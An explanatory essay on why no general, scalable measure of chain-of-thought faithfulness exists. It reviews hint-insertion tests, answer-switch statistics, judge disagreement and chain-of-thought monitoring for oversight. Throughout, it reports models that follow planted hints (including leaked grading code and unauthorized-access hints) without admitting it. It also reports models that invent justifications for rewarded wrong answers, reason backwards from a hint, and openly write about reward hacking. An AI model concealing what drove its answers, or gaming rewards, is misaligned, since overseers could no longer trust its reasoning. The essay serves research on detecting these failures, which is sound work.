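# Why there is still no general, scalable measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness

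## What faithfulness means and why it cannot be observed directly

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it gives a final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically note that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, then add the sides and answer 30 cm. A trace is this written reasoning together with the question and answer. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers have several families of methods for measuring it, but no single measure gives comparable scores across different tasks and models while using few enough resources for routine use.

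The technique started with users prompting ordinary models to think step by step, which often improved the answers. Developers of reasoning models go further, using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before acting or answering. This training mostly rewards the final result, not the text leading to it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe that text as working memory in a fairly literal sense. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or part of one). A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

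Overseers can read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models exploited flaws in their reward, or obeyed instructions planted on a website, and wrote about it openly in phrases like "Let's hack". The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends reading chains of thought as one of several layers of defense, since this can expose harmful intent before the model acts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that a second language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Being able to oversee a model this way is part of monitorability, which UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines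 as how well people can tell what a system is doing from the available evidence. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Ordinary research also relies on the chain of thought. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify what each assumed. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation.

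### Faithful, plausible, correct

The standard definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language-processing models in general, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It distinguishes this from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, developers could train a separate component on human-written explanations and use it to justify another model's decisions. The justifications would probably read well, but nothing would tie them to how the model reached its decisions. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

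Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them, a limit that still constrains the field. Anyone who understood the model well enough to give the right rating would not need the explanation. Human-written reference explanations fail for the same reason, because they record how a person thinks the model should reason. Checking whether an explanation is useful doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights would signal when to trust the model, but none of the highlights would describe the model's reasoning. The same problem presumably applies to language models used as judges, at least when the judge sees only the text.

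Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, because it doesn't depend on the answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects in which about 6.7% of the official answers are wrong. Those errors distort accuracy scores, but they don't affect whether a model that switched its answer after seeing a planted hint acknowledged the hint.

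A sum shows how far a correct answer and its explanation can diverge. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Part of the work was ordinary calculation, and part came from something like a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer was right and the method it described is valid, but that was not how the model had done the sum. (Strictly, the model gave this account afterwards and on request, so it is an explanation and not a chain of thought that came before the answer. The gap is of the same kind.)

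*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps constructed retroactively to rationalize a predetermined answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models do this. The researchers trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to flip the decision, the chain of thought often rationalized the new choice.

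Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is useless. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and a determined critic can find them. They want faithfulness judged by degree, which may vary by model, task or type of input. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a chain of thought need not spell out every internal computation, as long as it identifies the causally important factors and how they combine. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which factors are important.

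### Prompt, reasoning and answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which the prompt (P) can influence the answer (A). On the first, P → C → A, the model works the relevant information into the reasoning in its chain of thought (C) and answers from that reasoning. On the second, P → A, the information reaches the answer directly. The direct route is always open in a standard model, because the model can look back at both the prompt and the reasoning while it writes its answer. On this view, a chain of thought is faithful to the extent that the information that matters reaches the answer through C.

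Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning is *sufficient* if someone who saw only C could work out A. It is *complete* if it includes everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer. It is *necessary* if the model uses it, so that changing C would change A.

In the triangle problem, the written reasoning can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary. A model might have memorized the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 and its perimeter. It writes out the full derivation, and any reader could get the answer from it, so the reasoning is sufficient. If we delete the derivation, the model still answers 30 cm, so the reasoning is not necessary.

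A trace can also be sufficient, in that a reader could get the answer from it, and still leave out what mattered most. In another case that Barez and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation of 4 that didn't reveal where the answer came from. Analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the steps would lead to 4.

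Reasoning can also be necessary but incomplete. Suppose a model needs its written steps to narrow four options to two, then picks the one favored by a professor quoted in the prompt. Without the steps it would have answered differently, but they never mention the professor. If a model instead picks in effect at random, its reasoning is trivially complete because nothing in the prompt influenced the choice, but the reasoning doesn't determine the answer either.

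Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. That seems right for the verbal definitions but holds less cleanly for the formulas, because when the reasoning fully determines the answer, the prompt adds no further information about it, whether or not the hint appears in the text.

Unlike the other two, necessity cannot be established by reading alone. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows this in a small synthetic setting with a prompt, one intermediate step and a solution. Even when all three are consistent, an observer cannot tell genuine step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact. The paper therefore adds a stronger definition, under which the experimenter replaces the intermediate step with one that does not fit the prompt and checks whether the solution follows the new step or the prompt.

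Barez and colleagues use slightly different criteria. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, the account must be complete, and the reasoning must be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards such as logic. They describe these criteria as jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. It is better not to require soundness, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include its errors.

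### No label on the operative reason

Faithfulness is hard to test because a model's computation doesn't come with a record of the model's reasons. Researchers who look inside a model find a very large number of activations, spread across layers and positions in the text, with nothing to show which of them amounted to a reason for the answer.

A model may also have several reasons for an answer at once. An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and colleagues, gives the example of √144. A model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training, all in parallel. A written explanation is sequential and will usually present only one of these routes. Suppose an experimenter deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning and the model still answers 12. The step may have had no effect on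 the original answer, or it may have contributed to it and another route took over after the deletion. Researchers call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. The answer alone does not show which of these happened, and if each route would have been enough by itself, it is not obvious that a single reason exists.

Looking inside the model only partly helps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from partial chains of thought. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a language model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for one of the two models, DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. This is good evidence that some written deliberation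 is for show and some is not, but it concerns when an answer becomes readable, not why the model chose it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the more general point that a match between the text and selected internal signals may capture only part of the computation and is not a complete causal account.

So every existing method measures a proxy. Some check whether the model mentions a hint that the experimenter planted, others check whether the answer changes when the reasoning is changed, and others check whether the activations already contain the answer. These proxies need not agree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score better on one measure based on editing the reasoning. Scores on three other measures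 of the same type rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, which is a weak result for tests that supposedly measure the same thing.

### Grading a detector, and what it gets to see

In some artificial settings, researchers do know the operative reason because they put it there. They can then label traces as faithful or unfaithful and grade a detector against the labels. A common grade is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a random unfaithful trace a higher score than a random faithful one. If a detector scores three unfaithful traces at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two faithful ones at 0.5 and 0.2, the unfaithful trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

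A detector can have a high AUROC on each task even if its scores are not comparable across tasks. Suppose it gives an unfaithful arithmetic trace 0.9 and a faithful one 0.7, but gives an unfaithful legal trace 0.5 and a faithful one 0.3. The ranking is perfect within each task. Pooling the four traces lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the faithful arithmetic trace scores higher than the unfaithful legal one. Any single alarm threshold for both tasks would therefore misclassify at least one trace.

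Methods also differ in the access they need. With black-box access, an investigator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the investigator can also inspect and alter its weights and activations. A careful reader can catch some failures from the text alone, such as when a model calculates a hypotenuse of 16 and then adds 13 to the other sides. Planting a hint and checking whether the answer changes requires only black-box access. But Barez and colleagues classify hidden shortcuts, like the lookup table in the addition example, as detectable only by white-box methods, because the text can still be coherent. Outsiders rarely have white-box access to the leading proprietary models, and they may not even see the full reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately does not recommend that companies publish it, because it argues that public scrutiny would tempt them to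 clean it up.

### What "general" and "scalable" require

A general measure would produce scores that people can compare across tasks, model sizes and architectures. A 0.7 would have to mean the same thing on exam questions as on a long programming job, and for a small model as for a large one. Young tested a wide range of models, but on only one type of task, multiple-choice questions with planted hints. The 12 openly available reasoning models run from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Some use their whole network for every token, others use only a fraction of it, and one combines a Transformer with a different design called Mamba. Korbak and colleagues complained in 2025 that faithfulness tests typically cover only simple question answering, and Jia and colleagues set out to avoid "designing a new probe for every setting". Labeled test cases do not remove the problem, since, as *Enhancing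 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes, their "ground truth" stays tied to the particular tasks and constructions that supply it.

Developers could run a scalable measure routinely, on every new model and on long traces. Several of the more careful methods need too much compute for that. One way to find out which steps matter is to have the model regenerate its reasoning many times from different points. Boppana and colleagues warn that a thorough analysis of this kind can be computationally prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, even for simple behaviors. Sun and colleagues had trouble with compute even though their models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of their measures, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributes to the reasoning and to the answer, then compares the two. It took so much compute that they used it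 only to evaluate finished models, not in training.

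## Planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

Most published claims that models reason unfaithfully rest on the hint test, as Zaman and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* There is no record of a model's reasons for an answer, so the experimenter supplies a reason. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, notes the answer, then asks again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence.

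The score is the share of such switches in which the reasoning credits the hint. If a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and its reasoning credits the hint in 12 of those, its score is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions, on which the model kept its answer or moved to a third option, are excluded.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the features in their explanations.

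### Six hints and a correction for chance

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) brought the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used six kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: the user, or a Stanford professor whom the user cites, favors an option.
- Consistency: the conversation contains an earlier reply, supposedly the model's own, that gives the option.
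- Visual pattern: a black square marks the right option in a series of worked examples, then marks the hinted option in the real question.
- Metadata: formatted tags next to the question include a field with the answer.
- Grader hacking: a snippet of code, supposedly from the grading system, accepts only the hinted option.
- Unethical information: a message tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system, gives the answer, and leaves it to decide whether to use it.

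A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so it will sometimes land on the hinted option by accident. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is then perfectly faithful, but the raw score counts it as a failure. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that accidental switches spread evenly over the available options. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, *q* the share on which it switches to some other option, and *n* the number of options. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, *n* − 2 options remain, so accident should send the model to any particular option at a rate of *q*/(*n* − 2). The corrected score is

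raw score ÷ (1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)), with a ceiling of 1.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 80. If switches not caused by the hint are spread evenly, each of the three options received about 40 of them, so the hint caused about 160 of the 200 switches to the hinted option. If the reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer in 48 cases, the raw score is 48/200, or 24%, and the corrected score is 48/160, or 30%. The correction can only raise a score, and it is only as accurate as the assumption of an even spread, which fails badly for one kind of hint discussed below.

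Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a 2025 summary that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, averaged over hint types. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%. Faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought were also substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to save space.

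Chen and colleagues then tried to raise the score by training Claude on hard math and coding problems, with rewards for correct results. They hoped that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also report more in it. Scores at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, in relative terms, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a further experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments its reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often it made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

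### Twelve open models, and whether size matters

Both of those models date from early 2025, and two models are too few to show what the score depends on. Young ran the six hint types on 12 open models with 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those switches. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

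Acknowledgment rates varied about as much by type of hint as by model. The average rate was 35.5% for consistency hints, 53.9% for sycophancy, 69.9% for metadata, 77.7% for grader hacking and 79.4% for unethical information. Models acknowledged social pressure least often and hints that involved breaking rules most often, whereas Young had expected the subtle hints to go unmentioned most often. Individual models could vary more widely than these averages show. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy hints it followed and 96.4% of the grader hints, so an overall figure for that model would be hard to interpret.

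Young concludes that a model's family and training predict its faithfulness better than its size does. The evidence against a simple effect of size is decent. A linear fit of faithfulness to the logarithm of active parameters (those a model uses for each token) explains only 7% of the variation. GPT-OSS-120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, scored 84.9%, while QwQ-32B, with 32 billion, scored 56.3%. But 12 models is a small sample, and ByteDance does not disclose the size of the lowest scorer.

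The evidence that training affects the score is weaker. Young lists reinforcement learning as the training method for both the best and worst scorers. The models also differ in developer, data and architecture, so no comparison isolates the effect of training. The most closely matched pair is two models from the research institute AI2, which had similar training but have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one scored 24 points higher. Something other than size clearly matters, and training is a sensible guess, but when Chen and colleagues varied the training of one model, its score changed only modestly.

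Young's numbers also depend on which text counts as the reasoning. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a test based only on final answers would rate it as completely unfaithful.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. The first explanation is plausible. Chen and colleagues showed the model grading code, while Young told it in plain English which answer the grading key expected. Young's unethical hint also included a direct instruction to use the information.

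### The model has to take the hint

The test yields data only when a model switches its answer to follow the hint. If it never does, the score is undefined.

In May 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a document describing the models' tests and risks. It reported there that Opus 4 used planted hints much less than earlier models and "in some settings essentially not at all". In the September card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because the older tests relied on subtle misbehavior that recent models no longer regularly showed. In the October card for Claude Haiku 4.5, it called the best existing tests "unworkable on recent, relatively well-aligned models" and said that it was left without a reliable metric.

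METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found some independent support for this. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, it reran the original Claude 3.7 Sonnet test and matched Anthropic's results within error. But when METR moved to difficult math problems with a wider range of clues, the model often attempted the problem and ignored the clue, doing so more than 85% of the time for many clues. METR then used a special prompt, which it calls rather unnatural, to push models to use the clues, and kept only clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time.

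METR did this because the few cases in which a model follows a hint may not be typical. For instance, a model might follow hints mainly when the answer is easy to recognize, which is also when it has the least need to write about the hint. A low score would then partly reflect which cases were sampled. The same concern applies to any comparison between models. In Young's data, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted answer in 20.2% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6%, so their scores are based on different sets of questions.

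Some samples are also tiny. Zaman and Srivastava gave the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 a visual hint on 500 questions from OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and it switched its answer on six. It mentioned the hint in none of them, which gives a faithfulness rate of 0%, but six cases are too few to make that rate reliable. Young's version of the visual hint, which moved the wrong answer into first position, produced only 186 switches across all 12 models, and Young left it out of the comparison of hint types.

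Because the score depends on which cases qualify, a developer can also raise it without making the model any more likely to disclose its use of hints. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper placed around a model can score a perfect 1, provided that the model is deterministic, the hint still changes some answers, and a second model correctly identifies whether an explanation credits the hint. The wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation fails to credit and asks the question again. The model then returns to its original answer, and the case drops out of the count. The score is arguably legitimate, since the deleted hint has no influence on the new answer, but it would cover only the kind of hint that the wrapper is built to look for.

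### Thirty models, with correct and incorrect hints

The system cards were overstated. In 2026 a researcher using an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models: ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open ones. All of them still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less than the older ones, but far more than "essentially not at all". Fabien Roger of Anthropic had pointed out the mistake, and the researcher expected Anthropic to correct the cards.

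The replication separated hints that pointed to the right answer from hints that pointed to a wrong one. Models followed wrong hints less often, which may help explain the cards' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed correct hints quite often. Among wrong hints, the leaked grading code influenced it by far the most, while a user's stated opinion had almost no effect. The visual marker still worked on 24% of eligible questions. A tester who tried only wrong opinions from users could easily have concluded that the model no longer followed hints.

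All thirty models were also more faithful about wrong hints than about correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Young cites a similar earlier result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

One reason to suspect that the gap is partly an artifact is that the judge had to find both that the reasoning mentioned the hint and that the answer depended on it. Dependence is hard to establish when the hint is correct. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract-law question and reached option B by applying the standard rule on written agreements. The trace also mentioned that the metadata gave B, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on that hint. When the researcher counted only mentions, the median gap fell from 34 points to about 21.

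A model may also switch to the hinted answer because it solves the question on a second try. A correct hint can cause a switch only on a question that the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right when asked again without a hint. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Opus 4.1 about 31%. The correction for chance misses most of these switches because it assumes that switches not caused by the hint are spread evenly across the options, while these are concentrated on the correct one.

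Suppose a model got 1,000 questions wrong. Given a hint to the correct answer, it switches to that answer on 500 of them and to one of the two other options on 80. The standard correction subtracts 40 accidental switches, the average for the two other options, and leaves 460. But if the model would have solved 15% of the questions on a second try without the hint, 150 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and 350 remain. If the reasoning credits the hint in 175 cases, the faithfulness score is 38% by the standard method and 50% by the more accurate count.

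To address this, the researcher asked each such question five times without the hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model got right at least once. Scores for correct hints rose for almost every model. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but the gap stayed positive for all thirty models. METR had worried about the same thing and kept only problems that a model failed in all ten attempts.

The gap is probably real because it remained after each check in every model, though applying both checks together might shrink it further than either did alone. Its size is much less certain. Strong models get few questions wrong, so for most of them the results for correct hints are based on 14 to 63 MMLU questions and 11 to 83 GPQA questions. The newest closed models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so their scores are not comparable with those of older models. The researcher estimated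 about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are right.

A plausible explanation for the gap is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model writes about the conflict. A correct hint can lead the model to a sound derivation that doesn't need to mention the hint. If so, a tester can raise or lower a model's score by changing the mix of correct and wrong hints. Chen and colleagues used both kinds and Young used only wrong ones, so their averages are hard to compare, even leaving aside the judge. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model gets right without help. This largely removes the second-try problem, but it also limits the test to the hints that models mention most often.

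### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating reasoning as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. Any written explanation compresses the model's computation, so in their view the reasoning may be incomplete while what it does include still describes how the model got to its answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of fairly easy questions. The hint test classed roughly 80% or more of the switches as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other kinds of test to the same traces, one that replaces the reasoning with dots and one that makes the model unlearn individual steps. In many settings, these tests classed as faithful a sizable share of the traces that had failed the hint test, and for some models more than half.

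Their main new tool is a measure called faithful@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions the hint. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If there are *n* of these and *c* mention the hint, then for that question

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* responses drawn at random all leave the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if omission is a matter of compression, more attempts should eventually turn up a response that includes the hint. If the model is truly unfaithful, more attempts should not help.

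With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and visual hints, the curves for the small models hardly rose. Among the larger models tested, Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. They reject the alternative explanation that the model is only occasionally faithful and faithful@k selects the runs where it happens to be. They argue that randomly occurring faithfulness would not produce a steady rise, and would produce similar growth for every type of hint.

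The arithmetic doesn't support this. Faithful@k rises with *k* whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If 4 out of 40 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is already 0.88. Different mention rates can also explain the difference between hints. In Zaman and Srivastava's single-response data, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor in 17% to 20% of its switches, depending on the dataset. If each run independently had a 17% chance of a mention, 16 runs would produce at least one about 95% of the time. On the largest dataset, the model mentioned the metadata in 10 of 2,282 switches, and at that rate 16 runs would produce at least one mention about 7% of the time. So a model that mentions hints at random, at different rates for different hints, would produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one, much as they observed.

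Judge errors add to the problem, because one false positive among the *k* attempts counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against 100 traces they had labeled by hand and found that only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

A person or program that monitors a model usually sees only the chain of thought that led to the action. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions the hint is therefore also the wrong quantity for oversight.

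Their other evidence is stronger. They took reasoning that the model had written when given the hint but that did not mention it, placed it after the question without the hint, and measured how probable the hinted answer became. With the professor hint, the probability rose in every combination of the three small models and three datasets. The reasoning therefore contributed to the answer and did not just justify one the model had already settled on. In Jia and colleagues' terms, it was at least partly necessary but not complete.

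*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may subtly bias one sentence after another, with its effect building up mostly unmentioned. The model would then not decide to follow the hint at any single point, and its steps could accurately record how it reached the answer even though they never mention the hint.

Still, some of these traces are worse than incomplete, because they add a bad argument as well as losing a detail in compression. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples, the hinted reasoning takes "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. Other examples contain false statements that were absent without the hint. Tight limits on length are not a convincing general explanation either, since Chen and colleagues found that the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

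Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing mention does not prove that the written steps are false, and they acknowledge that not all chains of thought are faithful. They suggest reading the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence on its answer. This claim is narrower than the one most users of the test have made, but it is defensible. The practical concern remains, because someone relying on a medical answer would want to know that the model changed it because of a line of metadata, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

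### Influences nobody planted, and tasks without options

The hint test can only check for influences that an experimenter thought to plant, but real answers may depend on a memorized solution, a habit from training or an applicant's name on a résumé. Zaman and Srivastava note that researchers can measure and even remove the effect of a factor such as race or gender when they can specify it in advance. The hint test also requires this, so a good score on planted hints gives little assurance that a model's reasoning will mention other influences. Qwen3.5-27B's results on grader hints would not have predicted its results on sycophancy hints, even though both kinds of hint explicitly state an answer in the prompt.

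The dependence on multiple choice is easier to relax. *Unspoken Hints* plants hints in math and logic problems, including some from the AIME mathematics competition. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions so that a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. METR wrote hard math problems with whole-number answers for the same reason, and found that models almost always showed their work when a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. The correction for chance can't be calculated without a list of options, but these questions hardly need it.

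All of these tasks have one short answer that a hint can state and a program can recognize, but most work that people now give to AI agents does not. Suppose a comment in a code repository nudges an agent toward a particular design for a large program. Two runs without the comment would already differ in hundreds of ways, and the comment might shift the design a little without producing a recognizable hinted answer. The experimenter could not tell which runs the hint had influenced, and so could not pick out the runs needed to calculate a score.

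## How the choice of judge changes the score

A hint test ends with a person, or more often a program, reading the reasoning and deciding whether it admits that the hint influenced the answer. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, and the reasoning mentions it, then works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer. Two judges could give the same model different scores if one counts the mention as an admission and the other doesn't, because the reasoning presents the answer as the result of the working.

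Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this matters. The study reuses the 10,276 traces in which one of 12 open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and applies three classifiers to them:

- A keyword search with 38 text patterns, such as "professor believes" and "answer key database". Any match makes the trace faithful.
- A pipeline that starts with the same search, then sends every trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which decide by majority vote.
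- A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which reads every trace.

The keyword search classed 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. The keyword figure is a little doubtful because Young's breakdown by hint type implies about 82%, although the breakdown by model agrees with 74.4%.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The panel and the Sonnet judge had the same instructions, which were to accept a trace only if the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning used it as a reason for the answer. A hint that the model mentioned and then dismissed or verified independently did not count. The keyword search did not apply this condition.

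In an invented example, a model must find the average speed of a car that covers the first half of a route at 30 km/h and the second half at 60 km/h. Without a hint, the model correctly answers 40 km/h. With a hint that a professor favors 45, it writes: "The professor believes the answer is 45. Let me check. The average of 30 and 60 is 45, so the answer is 45."

The keyword search finds "professor believes" and labels the trace faithful. The pipeline does too, because it stops at a match without sending the trace to the panel. The Sonnet judge would probably label the trace unfaithful, since it mentions the hint but bases the answer on a separate, incorrect calculation.

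Other wordings would produce different verdicts. All three classifiers should accept "I get 40, but the professor believes the answer is 45, so I'll go with that". The keyword search would miss the admission in "I get 40, but someone with those credentials is unlikely to be wrong", though the panel and the Sonnet judge would probably catch it.

Both labels for the first trace are defensible. A reader learns from it that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, which may be enough to make them look more closely. But the trace presents the calculation as the reason for the answer, and the model had done that calculation correctly until it was given the hint.

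### How far the classifiers agree

Two classifiers that both say "faithful" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of traces on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "faithful", then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted 97.3% of the traces and the Sonnet judge accepted 53.9%. By chance, they would both accept 0.973 × 0.539 of the traces and both reject 0.027 × 0.461, for a total of 53.7%. They agreed on 56.5%, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

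| Hint type | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Traces only the pipeline accepted | Traces only Sonnet accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

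The kappa of 0.06 understates how closely the two classifiers are related, because their acceptance rates are so far apart. With the pipeline accepting 97% of traces and the Sonnet judge 54%, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064 even if the pipeline had accepted every trace that Sonnet did. Only 2 sycophancy traces passed the Sonnet judge and failed the pipeline, compared with about 30 expected if the two had labeled independently, while 883 passed the pipeline and failed the Sonnet judge. For these hints, the Sonnet judge behaves like a stricter version of the pipeline, as the distinction between mention and reliance would predict.

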